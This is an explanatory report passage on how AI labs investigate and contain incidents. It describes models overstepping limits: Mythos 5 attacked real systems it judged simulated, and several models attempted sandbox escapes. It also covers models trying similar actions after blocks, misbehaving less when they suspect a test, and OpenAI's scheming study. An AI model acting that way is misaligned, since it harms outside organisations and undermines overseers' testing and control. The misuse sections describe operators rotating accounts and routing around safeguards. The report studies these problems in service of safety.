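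Staff also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to upload the malicious package, it said they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. By action 250, out of nearly 1,900, the figure had fallen to about 15 per cent, even though the model had seen more of the real internet by then. It acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when the question came as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13 per cent otherwise.

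In the most informative experiments, staff added details just before the model committed to the upload, such as certificate information, that made the systems look more clearly real, and then let the model continue. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. If the model had attacked because of a mistaken belief, correcting that belief should have made it act outside the test environment less often.

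Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet kept the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of reruns. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier.

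Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text, into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated, the description indicated that it was real. The tool can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. The edited reruns are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the model's account of itself, but they start in the middle of a long transcript, so the model may partly be continuing what is already there.

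### A fix for the wrong cause

The same methods gave different answers for the other two models from July.

| Model | How it described its target | What rarely stopped it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Signs that the systems were real | A line stating that the host was on the public internet |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | A record showing that the business was years old | A note from the operator prohibiting access |
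| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | The name of a real company | A sentence in its own reasoning stating that the situation was real |

In July Anthropic had suggested that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had said it had internet access. A truthful prompt might well have stopped Mythos 5, and a lab that retested only Mythos 5 would have concluded that it had found the cause. But the same prompt would probably have had little effect on Opus 4.7, which already knew that the company was real and assumed that it had permission to attack. A successful retest shows that a fix works on the model and situation tested, but it is little evidence that the fix works on other models that did similar harm for a different reason.

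In July, Anthropic had also listed among its reasons for optimism that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself after recognising a real company. It had warned, however, that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When staff reran the transcript from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. It might still have stopped later. If every ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5 per cent chance, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 more actions. But if the same cause kept it going each time, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

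A much simpler change worked better. Staff told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model then gave up within four turns of losing its target in every rerun. A lab could easily add this instruction to its tests, but it would have to check that the command for giving up works. That command did not work in the January break-in.

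### Simulated attacks on 150 runs

Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted any of this. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic noted that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user's benefit and that its activations showed awareness of breaking the rules. But none of the tests had combined a hacking task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

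Anthropic has since built such a test, in which an automated auditor simulates the internet and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. Such actions include faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system. A second test used ordinary programming tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

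| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking test | Attempted escape in the programming test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

With 150 runs, the margin of error on the newer models' figures is about seven or eight percentage points, so the drop from 82 per cent is not due to chance. However, both newer models did worse on the hacking test than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs. Mythos 5 was such an outlier that a model can improve on it greatly and still be no safer than older models. A lab that announces an improvement should therefore compare the new model with the level it considers acceptable as well as with the model that caused the incident.

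In a third test, which copied parts of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, none of Anthropic's production models attacked. Anthropic also ran the test on a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks, and that version attacked in 38 per cent of runs. This makes the production models' result more convincing than most negative results, because it shows that the test could detect the behaviour in at least one model that had it.

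All these results come from simulations, and whenever a model did severe harm in the hacking test, it had correctly described the situation as in some way fake. In 76 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but described the people or organisations it met as bots or actors. A model that harms only what it correctly recognises as fake would never hurt anyone, so the remaining 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1 may overstate the danger. But Mythos 5 had also described its surroundings as simulated when it attacked real systems. A model's good behaviour towards systems it recognises as real is therefore reassuring only if it recognises them reliably.

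Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do severe harm when they did conclude it. The second improvement is more likely to hold outside the test, because the first depends partly on how convincing the auditor's fake internet was. Anthropic doesn't know how often ordinary use involves impossible tasks or unclear permissions, so nobody can convert the 33 per cent figure into a rate for real customers.

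### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can make its behaviour in a retest worse or better than it would be elsewhere. Mythos 5 did more harm when it regarded its surroundings as fake, but a model that has learned to expect scrutiny in tests may behave better in them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. A falling failure rate is consistent with both explanations.

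OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for hidden misalignment, had faced the same problem a year earlier. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt to train models out of scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. The researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of principles against deception before acting. They tested both models in more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently, so that success would require more than memorising the training tasks.

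Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, roughly a 30-fold reduction. In conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, but it is still a bad sign that the improvement was smaller in the more realistic conversations.

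The training had also made the models more likely to recognise a test. To test whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' chains of thought. Covert actions increased when they removed reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they inserted it. This is good evidence that awareness of being tested suppresses the behaviour and accounts for at least part of the measured improvement, though the researchers could not determine how much.

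Retraining could greatly lower a model's measured rate of misbehaviour just by making it suspect tests more often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of runs when it does not suspect a test and in 2 per cent when it does. If it suspects a test in one run out of five, its measured rate is 16.4 per cent. If it suspects a test in nine runs out of ten after retraining, the measured rate falls to 3.8 per cent, although its behaviour in each situation is unchanged. A lab can expose this by reporting the two groups of runs separately. But of 1,000 runs after retraining, only 100 would resemble real use. Even if none of those 100 showed misbehaviour, they would rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent.

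Sorting runs in this way also assumes that the lab can tell when a model suspects a test, but models do not always write their suspicions down. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers found traces of test recognition in models' activations and could alter them to change how readily a model complied with harmful requests. Labs can therefore look for unwritten suspicion in activations, but an activation detector also makes errors, and a lab would have to estimate its sensitivity as it would for any other monitor.

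Telling a model that it is in real use may not stop it from thinking it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports experiments on a model that researchers had built to produce a marker in its output when it thinks it is in a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also evaluate a deployed model. A lab that uses the more effective statement in its tests is telling the model something false, and the statement may work less well once models learn that test prompts can be untrue.

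Sometimes the evidence is too poor to use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among the limitations of its risk assessment, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

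### What each remedy lets a lab claim

A lab that discovers a misaligned behaviour has four main remedies. The table starts with the one whose success is easiest to verify.

| Remedy | What the lab can claim | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the model | This model has stopped misbehaving | Related models, and successors from similar training |
| Returning to an earlier version | The behaviour is back to its earlier level | How high that level was, and whether the next update will raise it again |
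| Blocking the behaviour from outside | Known forms of it rarely do harm where the blocks run | New forms, and uses without the blocks |
| Retraining | The tendency is weaker or gone | Whether the tests can show this |

A withdrawal is convincing if the lab can account for every copy and checkpoint, as OpenAI tried to do with its research model in July 2026. But withdrawing one model is not evidence about the models the lab releases next.

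OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, shows how quickly a lab can return to an earlier version. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, late on Sunday. On Monday they began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

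OpenAI could then truthfully say that the update was gone. The older version's everyday behaviour was well known, because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it had no comparable score for the older version, and "back to normal" meant back to a level of sycophancy that users had accepted. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance had liked it. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said that the updated model felt slightly off.

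Returning to the old version also left the cause in place. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to its training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If OpenAI had built the next update in the same way, the behaviour could have come back. So in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training and system prompts. Fortune (2025) reported that a full solution would probably require more substantial changes to how developers train models.

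This remedy would have been much less useful for Mythos 5. Its predecessors, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, did far better on the hacking test, but both had broken into real organisations, and both tried to escape in about half the runs of the programming test.

A lab can block a model's actions from outside without understanding the model's tendency to take them, which is a great advantage when the diagnosis keeps changing. How well the blocks work still depends partly on how the model responds. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally ended its attack after Claude Code's automatic mode blocked an action. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action instead, and the automatic mode blocked that too. Anthropic saw only simple attempts to get around the blocks, but it did not run enough tests to estimate how often such attempts would succeed.

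Only retraining can remove the tendency, and Mythos 5's history shows how hard it is to measure the effect. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. The first version's training included tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The second, trained without them, scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

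Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, staff trained a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training with a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The tests before release were too imprecise to show that the choice mattered, so the lack of a clear difference between the two versions in those tests was weak evidence that they were equally safe.

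Even this experiment doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour, and Anthropic says it found no single root cause. It has also repaired or removed many flawed training tasks. In some, Mythos 5 had justified guessing passwords or using a colleague's payment card by saying, correctly, that the website was only simulated. Such tasks may have taught the model to assume a simulation when in doubt. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, it can show that Mythos 5.1 behaves better in its tests, but not exactly why.

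The retests also have to be repeated for each new model. On tasks with verifiable answers, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially more capable than Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. METR was assessing the new model's ability to do AI research, not retesting it for recklessness. A more capable model may also be better at recognising a simulation, in which case the same score would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

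### From 10,000 clean tests to a million uses

Suppose a retrained model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the tests resemble real use, and the model can't tell the two apart. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. To rule out more than one failure per million uses, the lab would need to run about 3 million tests without a failure.

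A forecast can make better use of a smaller sample by measuring how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if the sampled answer was safe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a single answer shows the behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produces a safe answer today may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a dangerous one. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the paper forecasts how high those probabilities will be in a much larger set of queries.

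They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest queries, the share *S* with a score above ψ should then follow a straight line when plotted as a logarithm:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries. Suppose a lab tests 1,000 queries and finds that the top one in 100 have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and that the riskiest one in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, between queries at the one-in-100 level and the one-in-1,000 level. The method assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

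| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

If the lab had run each of its 1,000 queries once, it would almost certainly have seen no failures. But according to the forecast, a million similar queries would probably include at least one that produces the behaviour about once in every 15 attempts.

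Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. A simpler statistical method underestimated the true value 72 per cent of the time. For a lab deciding whether to release a model, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

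Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown, by giving a model multiple-choice questions under thousands of different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 0.05. But the average error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the likelier one, which is when a lab most needs a forecast. That was not much better than the simpler method's 0.18. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it does on open-ended tasks.

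The line depends on only ten points, so a few unusual queries in the test can tilt it. The researchers checked it only for increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries. They expect it to hold beyond that, but a lab that tests 10,000 queries and serves a billion would be extending it 100 times further than they checked.

A forecast can also fail because real queries differ from those in the test. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of queries from the same source, and they note that people who want to misuse a model may change their queries in response to its answers. The method probably would not have predicted the Mythos 5 incident, because Anthropic had never tested an impossible hacking task with mixed signals about whether it was real, and near misses on other tasks may be a poor guide to behaviour on that one.

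Measuring an agent's behaviour also takes much more time and computing power. For most of their chemical and biological forecasts, Jones and colleagues could get the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model's calculations. A break-in can happen in countless ways over hundreds of actions, so a lab would have to run each task many times and count the failures, and a single run can take more than a day. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to queries from real use, which would reduce the mismatch between tests and reality. But a lab could not safely have an agent repeat a customer's task thousands of times on the customer's own systems. It would need a simulated copy, which the model might recognise as a simulation.

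## Misuse campaigns: banned accounts at Anthropic and new limits on Grok

The people behind a misuse campaign can respond to whatever the lab does, whereas a retrained model stays as it is until the lab changes it again. Since 2025 Anthropic has banned spies, propagandists and rival AI companies, and some of them came back within days. In January 2026, a great many users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were exploiting one gap in it to make sexualised images of real people, so banning one group of accounts could not have solved the problem.

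### GTG-1002: two weeks unnoticed, then ten days of bans

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

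At a congressional hearing that December, Representative Seth Magaziner said he understood that Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, did not dispute the figure. He explained that the group had hidden where its traffic came from, split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless, and deceived Claude into believing the work was ethical (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

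Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. An immediate ban stops an account from doing more harm, but it also warns the operators, who can move to accounts the lab has not found. Waiting to ban all the accounts at once would have surprised the group but let the attacks continue. Anthropic did not publish how many accounts became active only after the first ban, which would have shown whether the group was replacing banned accounts.

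The bans are the only published evidence that the campaign ended. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only what the group did with Claude. It also found signs that the group had handed lasting access to victims' networks to other teams, who could have continued spying without Claude. *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’* (Smith, 2025) reported that Anthropic said it had thwarted the attack, but "thwarted" is too strong a word for a campaign with several successful break-ins.

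Anthropic notified affected organisations, which was probably the most useful step for the victims, since only they could remove intruders from their own networks. It did not claim that the group had given up. When a congressman asked whether the attackers might be lying in wait and watching Anthropic fix the problem, Graham answered that sophisticated actors were "now doing preparations for the next time".

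### What Anthropic means by "disrupted"

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the section on weapons, Anthropic explains that "disrupted" means it banned every account it could link to the operators, "which shut down the whole operation". Anthropic can tell from its own records which accounts it banned. To know that the whole operation had shut down, it would also need to know what the operators were doing without Claude.

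One case in this section doesn't fit the definition of containment. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic banned the accounts, but it had evidence that the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude. The group lost a useful tool but could still continue its weapons programme.

The table shows what Anthropic published about some of the other operations.

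| Operation | Known duration | Anthropic's action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage | About two weeks before detection | Banned accounts over ten days and notified victims | Not published |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Not published | Disrupted the activity, without giving a date | Not published |
| Political hacker using stolen access keys | About a month | Disrupted the activity | Not published |
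| Alibaba, copying Claude's abilities | Observed from May to July 2026 | Banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | Alibaba moved to a second pool |
| Covert platform for biology researchers | Not published | Banned all linked accounts in May 2026 | The operator was back within days |
| Surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Not published | Banned the developer | The system kept running |

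GTG-20006 is the most serious espionage case in the September report, and Anthropic gave no dates for it. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI at every stage, from choosing victims to sorting stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the code until the product no longer detected it.

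Without dates, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how long the group had access to Claude or how long it has been gone. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on one of the group's methods, which involved hijacking hotel Wi-Fi. The report supports Anthropic's account of what the group did, but not the claim that the group has stopped.

A ban could not recover what the group had already taken, which included mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The group had also registered its own devices in victims' systems to keep its access. As with Barracuda's email gateways, closing the route an intruder used doesn't remove one who is already inside. Anthropic said it had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but did not say how many of the 20 or more targets had received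 a warning.

### Copying campaigns that continued after exposure

Some of Anthropic's competitors send Claude huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers. This is called distillation, and companies often do it legitimately with their own models. Distilling Claude can transfer some of its abilities to a competitor's model, but it doesn't give the competitor Claude's weights.

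In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Seven months later, it named all three again, along with four other companies.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
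|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |

Better detection may explain part of the increase, and Anthropic did not say how long the earlier campaigns lasted. The figures still show that exposure, along with any other steps Anthropic took, had not made these companies stop.

Alibaba ran the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool. Anyone monitoring only the banned accounts would have seen their traffic fall to zero and could have concluded that the campaign was over.

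These companies often buy access from proxy services, which resell Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, which makes it harder for a company to keep a second set of accounts in reserve.

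The best evidence that a countermeasure changed an operator's behaviour is the case of Zhipu, another Chinese developer. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the attempt. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic could reasonably say that Zhipu had stopped targeting Fable's hacking abilities, but not that the campaign had ended, since Zhipu had moved part of it to another company.

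Stopping the campaign completely would not undo the copying. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the answers it collected to improve three versions of its Qwen model, and Anthropic cannot take those answers back, just as a lab cannot take back leaked weights.

### What a ban leaves open

After a ban, the lab knows the banned accounts no longer work. The operators may still have other accounts, use another company's model or run one on their own machines. They also keep whatever they have already obtained.

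The biology platform shows how quickly operators can return. It gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One of them wanted help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts involved and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the platform's traffic. Within weeks of coming back, the operator was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

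The platform's users also continued to reach Claude through companies whose "zero data retention" arrangements keep no record of what users ask. A lab that relies on stored records struggles to detect misuse there, just as polio workers struggled to detect cases in the closed parts of Borno.

The operator also changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Before each release, an automated test submitted prompts that Claude normally rejects, and failed if any reached Claude. Anthropic would then block fewer dangerous requests from the platform even if researchers were making as many as before, so a fall in blocked requests is poor evidence that misuse has declined.

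Stolen access keys also make misuse harder to contain. A French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties, think tanks and media used only stolen keys, and rotated between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Because there was no fraudulent account to ban, Anthropic or the keys' owners had to cancel every key the hacker held, including any not yet used, to end the access.

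Anthropic described these limits most clearly in a case from Mali. A consultant there had used Claude to build a system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic said its ban had disrupted the consultant's design work but did not affect the finished system, which runs a local model on local machines.

### Signs that an operator has returned

If a lab sees nothing from a banned operator for three months, the operator may have left, or the lab may have missed its return. Suppose the lab estimates an 80 per cent chance that the operator would return within that time and expects to detect 60 per cent of such returns. After three quiet months, the chance that the operator is back and undetected is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.2), or 62 per cent. If the lab would detect 95 per cent of returns, the chance falls to 17 per cent.

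To make such an estimate, the lab has to measure how well it recognises returning operators. It can start by checking whether a new account shares servers, payment cards or internet addresses with a banned one. Anthropic traced one reseller of Claude partly because its operators logged in through proxies that a banned network had also used. But careful operators will change their servers and cards, so fewer matches may mean only that operators have become more careful.

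People who misuse AI models often find it harder to change their habits than their addresses. A person in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts but used the same program to request batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic expects this operator to try again and has built detectors for the pattern.

The time between a new account's first misuse and its detection is more informative than the number of bans. If the lab takes *D* days to detect each new account and the operator needs *R* days to replace it, the operator has access for *D*/(*D* + *R*) of the time.

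| Days to detect | Days to return | Share of time with access |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 82% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 14 | 30 | 32% |
| 14 | 0 | 100% |

With these invented figures, a lab that bans the same operator every 17 days could report many successful disruptions while the operator had access most of the time. The last row describes an operator with replacement accounts ready, as Alibaba had. Even the second row may overstate the lab's success, because GTG-50014, a criminal group that Anthropic also banned, completed one data theft in only hours.

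The lab can also count how many known victims have been warned and how many have confirmed that they removed the intruder. These counts show how much of the harm can continue without Claude, though not whether the operator has stopped using Claude. For GTG-1002, confirmation from every organisation that was breached would have addressed the risk that other teams were still inside.

Reports from other providers are especially valuable because they don't depend on the lab's own detectors. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had returned to OpenAI's service after an earlier removal. Anthropic investigated and found a Claude account producing batches of 50 fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Outside tips led Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations in its September report, the Kenyan one and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic.

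Those two tips aren't enough to calculate Anthropic's surveillance sensitivity, because outsiders may also have known of operations that Anthropic had already found. A lab could estimate its sensitivity by recording how many of the operations reported by outsiders it had already detected and how many it had missed. If other companies reported 20 returning operators in a year and the lab had already detected 14 of them, the estimate would be about 70 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, since operators careless enough for one company to notice are also easier for another to catch.

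### Grok: new limits and a retest

In January 2026 xAI faced worldwide criticism because users had asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Grok is built into the social network X and has its own app. On January 9 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but people could still make images in the app without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The limit reduced the number of people who could misuse Grok this way on X, but it did not stop subscribers from doing so.

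X announced further technical restrictions on January 14. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported a think tank's analysis of Grok content from mid-January, most of which showed nudity or sexual activity. The result was a bad sign, but Grok also had an adult content mode, so nudity alone doesn't show that Grok was still undressing real people without their consent.

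Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the new limits by uploading photographs of themselves or colleagues fully clothed and asking Grok to alter them (Gairola, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*). They invented scenarios in which the person in the photograph had not consented or was particularly vulnerable. In the first round, in mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. After a second round, Reuters reported on February 3 that the problem continued (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026).

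The reporters used their own photographs, so they could test the behaviour without harming strangers. They also told Grok that the subjects did not consent, so xAI could not blame an ambiguous request. The failure rate was 45 in 55, or 82 per cent, and the margin of error gives a range of about 70 to 90 per cent. That range applies only to requests like the reporters', which were not a random sample of what users ask. Measuring how much the January 14 restrictions helped would also require results for the same prompts from before that date.

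The limits X announced on Grok's public output had some effect. The Independent reported that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the same flood of sexualised images, but the reporters found that the chatbot would still make them when asked. X could have truthfully said that the public activity had fallen sharply, but the cause remained because nothing reliably stopped Grok from making the images.

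xAI had earlier called the problem an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing its safeguards, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). When Reuters sent detailed questions about the new results, xAI repeatedly replied with the stock phrase "Legacy Media Lies". That gave readers no reason to doubt the test. A useful reply would have identified a flaw in the method, or given the number of similar requests that Grok had recently refused and fulfilled.

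Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation, which suggests concern but doesn't establish whether the new limits worked. The OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, doesn't independently confirm the result, because it relies on Reuters' investigation and its summary is AI-generated.

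### What outsiders can check

Nine reporters showed that Grok's gap was still open using only an account and some photographs. Outsiders can't run a comparable test to find out whether GTG-1002 has returned to Claude, because they can't search Anthropic's accounts. Other providers, security companies and victims can each see part of the group's activity, but only Anthropic can see its use of Claude. Even Anthropic may not recognise the group, which has every reason to look like a new customer.

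A retest is also much better at showing that a gap is open than that it is closed. Even if Grok had refused all 55 requests, its true failure rate could still have been as high as about 5 per cent, by the rule of three. The reporters might also have missed a wording that other users had discovered. To check that a gap is closed, outsiders would have to repeat the test with more prompts, in the app as well as on X, and again after each update.

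The reporters also could not count the images that other people were making in private. xAI had records of those images, and a regulator with the power to demand them could compare the number of harmful images before and after January 14. A convincing claim that the Grok incident was contained would therefore have combined an outside retest with xAI's own counts. Even then, the people in the photographs would not have known how many copies users had already saved.

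Anthropic could similarly let outsiders test how well it detects returning operators. It could hire an independent team to imitate banned groups, using new identities and harmless targets, and measure how many of the team's accounts it detects and how quickly. The result would overstate Anthropic's ability to detect a state intelligence service if the team was less patient or less well funded than one, but it would still be far better evidence than a list of bans.

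### The case for saying little in public

Labs have good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. If Anthropic revealed that it had recognised a group by a shared payment card, the group would use different cards. Even the average detection time could help operators, because one who knows that a lab usually takes 14 days to detect misuse can plan to finish in 10. In its biology cases, Anthropic also withheld the names of countries, institutions and pathogens, partly because the researchers may not have intended harm and identifying them could endanger them.

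However, operators also learn from their own tests, not just from what labs publish. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would make it reveal its reasoning. The company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Operators also know when a ban has taken effect, so a lab reveals very little by confirming the date.

Labs can usually publish results without revealing methods. Anthropic disclosed that the biology operator had returned within days, but not how it had recognised the operator. For GTG-1002 and GTG-20006, it could likewise give the date of the last known activity and the number of linked accounts found since the first ban. If detection times for a single group are too sensitive, it could publish a yearly figure for all returning operators. Labs can privately give partners the details that would help someone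 evade detection, as Anthropic did when it told Apple and Google how a network of deceptive dating apps had avoided their reviews.

Graham argued at the hearing that companies should share threat intelligence as attacks happen so that others can respond quickly. The Kenyan case supports his argument, but it supports private sharing between companies at least as much as public disclosure. The public needs an accurate description of what has stopped more than it needs technical indicators. A lab that can't publish its evidence can still say that it has banned the accounts it found and is watching for the operators' return, without claiming to have shut down the operation.

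Secrecy is much harder to defend for a gap like Grok's. Anyone could ask the chatbot and see whether it still complied, so xAI would have helped abusers very little by publishing how often the new limits failed.

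## What reporting rules require before an incident is closed

A lab that keeps its evidence from the public may still have to show some of it to a regulator. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules on reporting serious AI incidents. These rules set deadlines for a lab's first report, but none requires anyone outside the lab to agree that an incident is over.

### California: no closing report

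The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
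- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.
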